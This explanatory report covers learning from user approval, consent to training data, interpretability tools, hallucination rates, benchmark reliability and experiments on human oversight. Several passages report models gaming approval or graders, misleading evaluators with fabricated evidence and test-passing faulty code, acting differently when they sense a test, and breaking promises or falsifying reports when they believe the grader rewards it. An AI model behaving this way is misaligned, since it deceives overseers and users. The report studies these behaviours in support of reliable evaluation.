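Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score is an estimate of what expert annotators would prefer, because it came from a second reward model that Meta had trained on such annotators' comparisons. Even so, the table shows a trade-off that OpenAI's account only suggests.

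Han and colleagues chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, and because the reward model predicted them well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. But people often give a heart as they end a conversation, and the versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close conversations early. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

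Training directly on users' reactions avoids the errors a reward model makes in predicting them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a video app, where watch time rose by 0.61% with direct training and by 0.54% with a reward model. Direct training wouldn't have solved Meta's problem, though, because the reward model's predictions were correct. Users did give more hearts, even as the estimated helpfulness of the answers fell.

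### What users are told and can refuse

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The rules for the products discussed here come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, GitHub's announcement of its 2026 policy and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*:

| Product | What the company may train on | How an individual can refuse | Business customers |
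|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Conversations and coding tasks | Opt out in the settings or privacy portal, or use a Temporary Chat in ChatGPT | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
| GitHub Copilot, since 24 April 2026 | Prompts, suggestions, surrounding code, file names and ratings | Opt out in the privacy settings | Excluded |
| Cursor | Prompts, code and actions in the editor | Turn on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

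Opting out of training often covers less than users might expect. At OpenAI the opt-out applies only to new conversations, and Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) warns that opting out doesn't erase data a company already holds. Rating an answer can also override the opt-out. If someone who has opted out discusses a medical diagnosis for twenty messages and then clicks thumbs-up on the last answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

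GitHub says in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it doesn't train on the contents of private repositories (projects that only chosen people can see) while they are in storage. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub may train on the prompts and code snippets from that session unless the programmer has opted out.

The rules can also depend on the country or the feature. According to Begeek, Meta gives users in the European Union a way to object that isn't available everywhere. In *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing any data terms for it.

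People who agree to training also have little control over who holds their data later. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and that the product is now called Grok Build. Someone who left Privacy Mode off in 2025 was sharing code with an independent start-up that now belongs to a much larger company. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows that employees were also concerned about where data had gone, though an investigation doesn't prove that anything improper happened.

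Stored training data can also be stolen. In November 2026, Cursor disclosed in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker had used a key exposed by a supplier to copy records of coding sessions. Most of the records were from 2025, and Cursor was allowed to train on them because the users had Privacy Mode off. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of such users, but a few records contained login credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into other systems.

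Consent rules also affect what the models learn. Because GitHub excludes business accounts, its new data will come mainly from people with individual plans, whose code may differ from that of large companies. It also has data from Microsoft employees, and reports that training on it raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. Higher acceptance rates are weak evidence of better code, since GitHub itself has warned about relying on them.

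### When approval tracks quality

Approval is most informative when people use a result before they judge it and have to deal with its mistakes. A programmer who accepts suggested code may only have glanced at it. If the code is still there a week later, it has probably run many times, and a colleague may have reviewed it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job can rate the answer within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. A pleasant tone influences that quick rating much more than it influences a programmer's decision to keep code.

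Training on users' approval can increase the number of errors they miss, even when they notice most errors. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 70 are correct, 20 contain an error that users notice and 10 contain an error that they don't. Users approve of 80. Training then replaces the 20 answers with noticed errors, half with correct answers and half with answers containing errors that users don't notice. Users now approve of all 100, and 80 are correct, so the model has improved. But the number of unnoticed errors has doubled from 10 to 20, and further ratings from the same users won't reveal them. To find them, the developer has to check some of the approved answers independently.

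## Audits of models and tests: why checking has to be repeated

When a developer checks a sample of approved answers, the result applies to one version of the model and one set of requests. The argument for continuing to check as long as people use the model rests on four claims:

1. Nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough to certify how it will behave.
2. A model's answers can be fluent and false, so their tone doesn't give the errors away.
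3. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs that the model will meet.
4. Models, users and uses change, so test results go out of date.

Engineers have to infer a language model's behaviour from samples of its output because they can't read the model the way they read the drawings of a bridge, which let them rule out some failures before anyone uses the bridge.

### What researchers can read inside a model

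A developer can look up every weight in its model and record all the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it writes an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean, which is much harder than recording them.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that a complete explanation had proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

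An easier way to follow a model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tools that translate activations into ordinary text have made more progress than the attempt at a complete account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses three copies of the same model:

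1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, processes a text, and researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy turns that activation into a written explanation.
3. The third copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a harder test, Anthropic trained a small model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Even with the tool, at least 85% of attempts failed, although the auditors knew there was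 something to find.

The explanations also include many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four tools of this kind that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text that had produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different names, all wrong. A second language model, which saw only the explanations, could still correctly answer questions about the original text's topic, tone or grammar 79–86% of the time.

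Training partly explains this. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Training rewards explanations that help rebuild the activation, and a false detail can help if it points in roughly the right direction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) criticizes using the reconstruction score as a test of truth for the same reason. An unsupported claim about the text might still describe something real inside the model, but researchers have no known correct description of the model's internal state to check it against.

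Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The company runs monitors based on such tools in its products, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons (the individual units of a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an image model that shaped the field's early pessimism, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them did. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't establish what billions of them do together on a request nobody has tried, so models would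 still need testing, just as software does even though programmers can read every line.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted not knowing. Its test has 3,000 private questions on business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

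hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. It means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. These are some of the results from autumn 2026, taken from the definition page, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

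| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Raising it from medium to high nearly tripled Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, so test results at one setting may not apply to the same model at another.

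A model can have a high hallucination rate but give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of only 8%, one of the lowest, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

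The rate can even rise when a model improves. For example, a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 200 has a rate of 100 out of the 300 it didn't answer correctly, or 33%. If the next version correctly answers 100 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 100 out of 200, or 50%. People choosing a model should therefore also look at the number of false answers and at how a refusal would affect them. When a model declines a pharmacist's question about a dose, the pharmacist has to spend a minute with a reference book, whereas a false answer could harm a patient.

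*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, traces guessing to both training and scoring. A model can learn spelling from many consistent examples, but strangers' birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

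On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the questions. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The researchers' remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that has a probability p of being right is then worth, on average:

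p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%, so answering helps a model's score only when the model is that likely to be right. Cursor's reward for code suggestions applies the same rule with a threshold of 25%.

Artificial Analysis (2025) adopted a penalty for similar reasons when it introduced its knowledge test in November 2025. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for every wrong one, on a version of the test that omits the easiest questions. Reliability has improved, but the remaining false answers look much like true ones, and readers have fewer examples to learn from.

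### What a clean test result can rule out

Suppose a team draws 300 requests at random from real use, checks the model's answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 good answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual statistical convention, the team can't rule out failure rates up to about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

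More generally, the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open is about 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Random tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The calculation only sets a limit on how bad the model could be, and the model may be much better than that. The limit also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet.

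The sample has to represent the people who will use the model. If the 300 requests include ten in each of 30 languages, the model could pass all ten in one language and still have a failure rate of up to 26% in that language (at that rate, it would pass all ten with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%). A team could easily miss a problem like the one with Egyptian Arabic in Apple's translation experiment. A sample of today's requests also can't represent next year's users.

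The person or program grading the answers must also notice the failures. A grader that misses half of them will record a true failure rate of 2% as 1%, so finding no failures in 300 tests does not rule out a true rate of 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's activation tool found signs that the model was representing the situation as a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The figure was under 1% in conversations with real users. It was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions such as deleting important files, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The tool's individual explanations are unreliable, and these signs don't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But if a model is more careful when a task looks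 like a test, adding more such tests won't reveal how it acts elsewhere.

Random sampling is least informative about deliberate misuse. One user in a million might find a wording that gets past a model's safety rules. Once that user posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day.

### The evaluation cycle

Developers deal with these limits by combining several kinds of test and repeating them for each version. A health service preparing an assistant for patients might begin with an evaluation set of real questions, sampled separately for each language and age group. These questions have to be kept out of the training data, along with close copies such as the same question with a different patient's name.

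The next problem is deciding what counts as a good answer. HealthBench is a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Criteria for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An answer that met only the first criterion would earn 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%.

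The scoring rule can matter as much as the criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score with partial credit is 95%, but only 36% of its answers meet all 20. The stricter rule makes sense for a contract or a prescription, where one error can make the whole document useless.

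Criteria can also leave gaps, because experts can list what a good answer needs but not everything a model might make up. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, graders compare each finished document with its sources. A document that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

An ordinary sample contains few of the requests most likely to cause trouble, so testers also write adversarial examples. For the health assistant, they might describe a heart attack as indigestion, put a false dose in the question, or claim to be a doctor to get a dangerous answer. Each failure shows a specific weakness that developers can fix, and they can then keep the example as a test. The share of these examples that the assistant fails isn't an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

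Developers also run regression tests, the fixed tests that every new version has to pass, because a model that improves overall can get worse at a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's main index, but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. A company that relied on the old model for such answers would have been worse off after upgrading.

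Passing a regression test once is weak evidence, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests three or five times. A health service would want more repeats for questions about emergencies than for questions about opening hours.

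A developer can release a new version to a few users before releasing it to everyone. In October 2026, for example, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available only to selected users. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 tests. If a product has a million uses a day and 1% of them go to the new version, that failure should occur about once a day. Somebody still has to notice it, as users did with the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

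Failures found after release go into the next set of tests, and the cycle starts again. It also restarts when a supplier changes its model, which can happen often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the index on 27 October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day, and by 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 held it. A company that always switched to the leader would have had to repeat its tests twice in three weeks.

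### How tests wear out

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once nearly every model gets nearly every question right, a test can't separate a good model from a better one. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index in September 2026. The company had put off changing the index for months because a stable set of tests makes it easier to compare models over time, but it decided that models were improving too fast to keep waiting.

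SWE-bench Verified, the programming test mentioned earlier, had two other problems. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and checks the model's repair with hidden tests. OpenAI created the collection in 2024, after paying 93 software developers to screen out unclear or unfair tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered SWE-bench Verified useful. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found serious flaws in about 59% of them. Many hidden tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because they required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which is hard to prevent when the projects are public.

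Together, these faults make a high score hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 tasks had serious flaws, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the original repairs might fail most of those and score around 84%. A model could beat that score by remembering the names that the hidden tests required, so scores near the top of the scale may reflect memory more than skill. The developers who screened the tasks in 2024 had missed many of these flaws, which mattered much more once models could solve most of the sound tasks.

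Results on ARC-AGI-3 changed even faster. This test puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, leaving it to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, released it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI later announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's confirmation of that result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup.

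Both results are real measurements of the same model. A setup includes the instructions, the tools and how the software tracks earlier moves, and developers may reasonably adapt these for their own products. But a fair comparison requires the same setup for every model. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, and the model that had a perfect score on another setup came second.

A perfect score also measures only what the test contains. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and says that most of the feedback has been negative. This is one writer's summary of users' reactions and may overrepresent complaints. Still, it is consistent with a perfect score on a test where the model must discover a fixed goal, because a user's goal may be vague or change halfway through.

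Many testers now keep their questions private. In the October version of its index, Artificial Analysis took 60% of the score from tests with private questions or withheld answers. It also removed public and very easy questions from its knowledge test and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. But leaks don't always spoil a test. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of the new knowledge test, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points. The public questions apparently hadn't given any model much of an advantage at that time.

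Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a test that is kept private. Northcutt and colleagues could find the wrong labels in ten well-known collections only because those collections were public. A private test therefore needs its own auditors. They should recheck the answer key whenever strong models agree on an answer that differs from it, to find out whether the key is wrong or the models share a mistake.

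### Checks by people and checks by machines

The four claims are a good reason to keep checking a model, and to use checks that don't depend on its own judgment. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that judged their own purchases lost most of their gains. The activation tools have a similar weakness. The copy that writes an explanation and the copy that scores it learn together, and neither is rewarded for being right about the text.

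A program or a language model can do a separate check instead of a person. In Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests, programs check the finished work in both Terminal-Bench tests, and language models do some or all of the grading in at least three others. Artificial Analysis also lists a test of office software whose grade depends on the final state of the databases. A check like that would have caught the uncancelled flights in Kongsilp's customer-service test without anyone reading the conversation.

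But a language model used as a grader is, like the models it checks, opaque and sometimes wrong, and its developer may change it. Grading programs are easier to inspect, but they contain mistakes too. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, and its makers released it because they had updated the programs that score them. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra has become very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where this differs from what the user meant. If so, using a second AI grader of the same kind could confirm the first one's mistake.

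People have the same problems. Nobody can read a surgeon's brain, surgeons can be confidently wrong, and an exam covers only a sample of the cases they will meet. Hospitals deal with this by licensing surgeons, recording their results and investigating deaths, so the comparison supports repeated checking. It also means that a model's opacity and unreliability don't by themselves show that a human checker is better than a machine. Only experiments that compare how many errors each one catches can show that.

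The case for using people is stronger when deciding what the model is for and which failures matter most. A program can check that an assistant booked the cheapest flight, but it can't determine whether the traveller would have paid £20 more to avoid a night at the airport. A language model may predict the traveller's answer well, but the traveller is still the one who can say whether the prediction was right.

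The amount of checking needed also limits what people can do alone. At three minutes each, reading 300 random answers takes 15 hours, and even if the readers find no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take 30,000 answers and 1,500 hours for every new version. For rare but serious failures, it is more practical to divide the work as in the labelling projects, with machines searching all the answers and people reading the suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

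## Experiments on how well people catch model errors

People who check a model's suspicious answers and a random sample of the rest need to be able to recognise wrong answers. Experiments since 2024 have tested how well people do this and whether training a model on human approval makes it harder.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people judged answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had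 ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The training used substitutes for human approval. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model that imitated people's judgments on this kind of task and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only a few simple ones.

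| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose after training, although the models were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

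The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs often passed all of those tests, and were harder to read because they were less often divided into small, named parts. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Three minutes was also too short to check the answers, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

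The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could only favour arguments that sounded good. The model therefore had little chance of learning which answer was right.

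Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it isn't known how convincing the new model's wrong answers are. However, the original trained model got about 50 of every 100 answers wrong, and evaluators would have accepted about 35 of those. The new model gets 28 wrong, so even someone who accepted every answer would accept fewer wrong ones.

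Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long document either. That is true of many evaluators, but the experiment therefore tested a case where the judge can't check the answer and the model often can't find it. Their own comparison supports this reading, since models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often. The programming result is less affected. The software cut off the end of about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task.

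#### Later tests of human approval

The models in that experiment had only 7 billion parameters and are long out of date. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested a different model and also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading in a test called Marketplace. These figures don't show how many of the misleading statements the evaluators noticed.

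People can also fail to notice changes to their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their stated preferences. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu ran similar tests on fifteen language models acting as judges. The models detected nearly every swap while their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, but missed more than half once it was removed. When the prompt applied explicit social pressure to agree, almost all of the models did.

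Wu then trained reward models on partly corrupted preferences. The difference the models learned between good and bad answers halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. That fits the formula for random labelling errors, under which the difference halves when a quarter of the labels are wrong. But the usual test, accuracy on pairs of answers, hardly changed, so a team that checked only accuracy could miss the damage.

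Some of these preferences may have been weak to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people in the PRISM collection rated identical content anywhere from one end of the scale to the other. It suggests asking the same person twice to find items on which people have no settled opinion. A team could then leave those items out of training, or ask for a judgment of fact instead of a preference.

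### Models that side with the grader

An evaluator who catches every wrong answer still can't tell why the model gave the right ones. A model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high grade will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards honesty. Their answers will differ only when the second model predicts that the grader will reward something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such a difference by changing what a model believed. They took versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task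 at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at any cost.

Both copies then did a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
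|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise almost 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty barely changed this rate, while learning that the grader wanted honesty cut it to 9%. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

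The researchers used the same method on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late version followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early one did, whether that preference conflicted in the documents with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict was between two of the other three, which makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main programming tests and mixed on the other two.

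The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers already knew. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests favored the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. None of these models is the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training, so the effect may differ in size there. Still, evaluators have reason to vary what a model can infer about who is grading it, as well as to repeat the checks.

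### When a person and a model decide together

The evaluators in Wen's experiment judged a model's answers. In many workplaces, people use a model's answers to make decisions, so the quality of the final decision matters more than the number of errors they spot. Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses when the task was to make a decision, such as classifying a case, and when the AI was better than the person. It led to gains when the task was to create something and when the person was better than the AI.

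Some arithmetic shows why this can happen. If the model is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share w of its right answers, then:

change in accuracy = c × (1 − a) − w × a

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the person reviewing its answers would be right 70% of the time working alone. The reviewer corrects 30% of the model's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. In 100 cases, that fixes 3 errors and introduces 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. If the model were right 98% of the time, overturning 5% of its right answers would introduce 4.9 errors, and there would be only 2 to fix.

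Now suppose the model is right 70% of the time and a more expert reviewer would be right 80% of the time alone. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the model's errors and again overturns 5% of its right answers, accuracy rises to 84.5%, higher than either achieves alone.

Wilson and colleagues infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the meta-analysis compares each pair of person and model with whichever member does better alone. In the examples, the pair with the better model reached 88.5% and the pair with the weaker model reached 84.5%, although only the second pair beat both its members. The person in the first pair would have reached only 70% alone, so an organisation that can't legally or sensibly let the model decide by itself may still gain from using it.

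#### Why training feedback is a different job

Reviewing a model's finished answer and giving feedback for training can look identical on screen, but mistakes in the two tasks have different effects. If a pharmacist misses a wrong dose, the patient may take it. A dose mislabeled by an annotator may be one of thousands of training examples, and correct labels on similar examples can outweigh the mistake. The annotator can also work on a sample, take a week over it and ask a colleague, whereas a reviewer usually has to decide every case before the answer goes out.

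For this reason, a poor reviewer may still supply useful corrections. In the example with the 90% accurate model, the reviewer challenged 7.5 answers in 100 and was right about 3 of them. Applying the reviewer's decisions unchecked would have made the service worse, but if a second expert settles the disputed cases before training, the team finds those three errors by rechecking seven or eight answers.

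But training a model on people's approval can also increase the number of errors they miss, as it may have done in Wen's programming task. The meta-analysis measured joint decisions, so it provides little evidence about whether corrections improve the next version of a model. Even when corrections do improve a model, its users may not catch the errors that remain.

### What giving feedback does to people's trust

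People's overall impression of a model affects how carefully they check it, and correcting the model could change that impression. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested this in three experiments with systems that were right 80% of the time throughout. Some participants were told that the system was learning from their feedback, but it never changed.

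In the first experiment, 107 Mechanical Turk workers looked at three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some said only whether the result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The other two experiments, with 144 Mechanical Turk workers and 94 university students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The system listed the five words that had most influenced each decision, and some participants could replace them with words they thought more relevant.

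| | Faces in images | Passages of text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy from first round to last | Fell | Rose in both experiments |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| Other effects of more detailed feedback | People thought the system had got worse by a larger amount | None |

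In the expanded experiment, which combined data from the team's earlier study, published in 2020, with data from new participants, giving detailed feedback significantly affected only how much people thought the system had changed. Being told that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback on the objective task, finding faces, lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the team found this in the 2020 study, not in the expanded experiment.

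Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that drawing boxes makes obvious mistakes memorable, while choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and draws people towards the system's reasoning. They could be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text system explained its decisions.

The clearest result is that people can misjudge whether a system is improving even when they are good at judging single cases. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the system's errors or of its correct results. The remaining participants still thought that one unchanging system was getting worse and the other was getting better. A company that asks its annotators whether a new version has improved should therefore also measure its performance.

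### Machines as checkers

A model can help people find errors by writing a critique, a list of suspected faults for them to check. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that their critique-writing model found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most such helpers have not been tested on errors that mislead people. A critic trained on ordinary bugs might miss those in code from a model that has learned to write bugs that pass simple tests.

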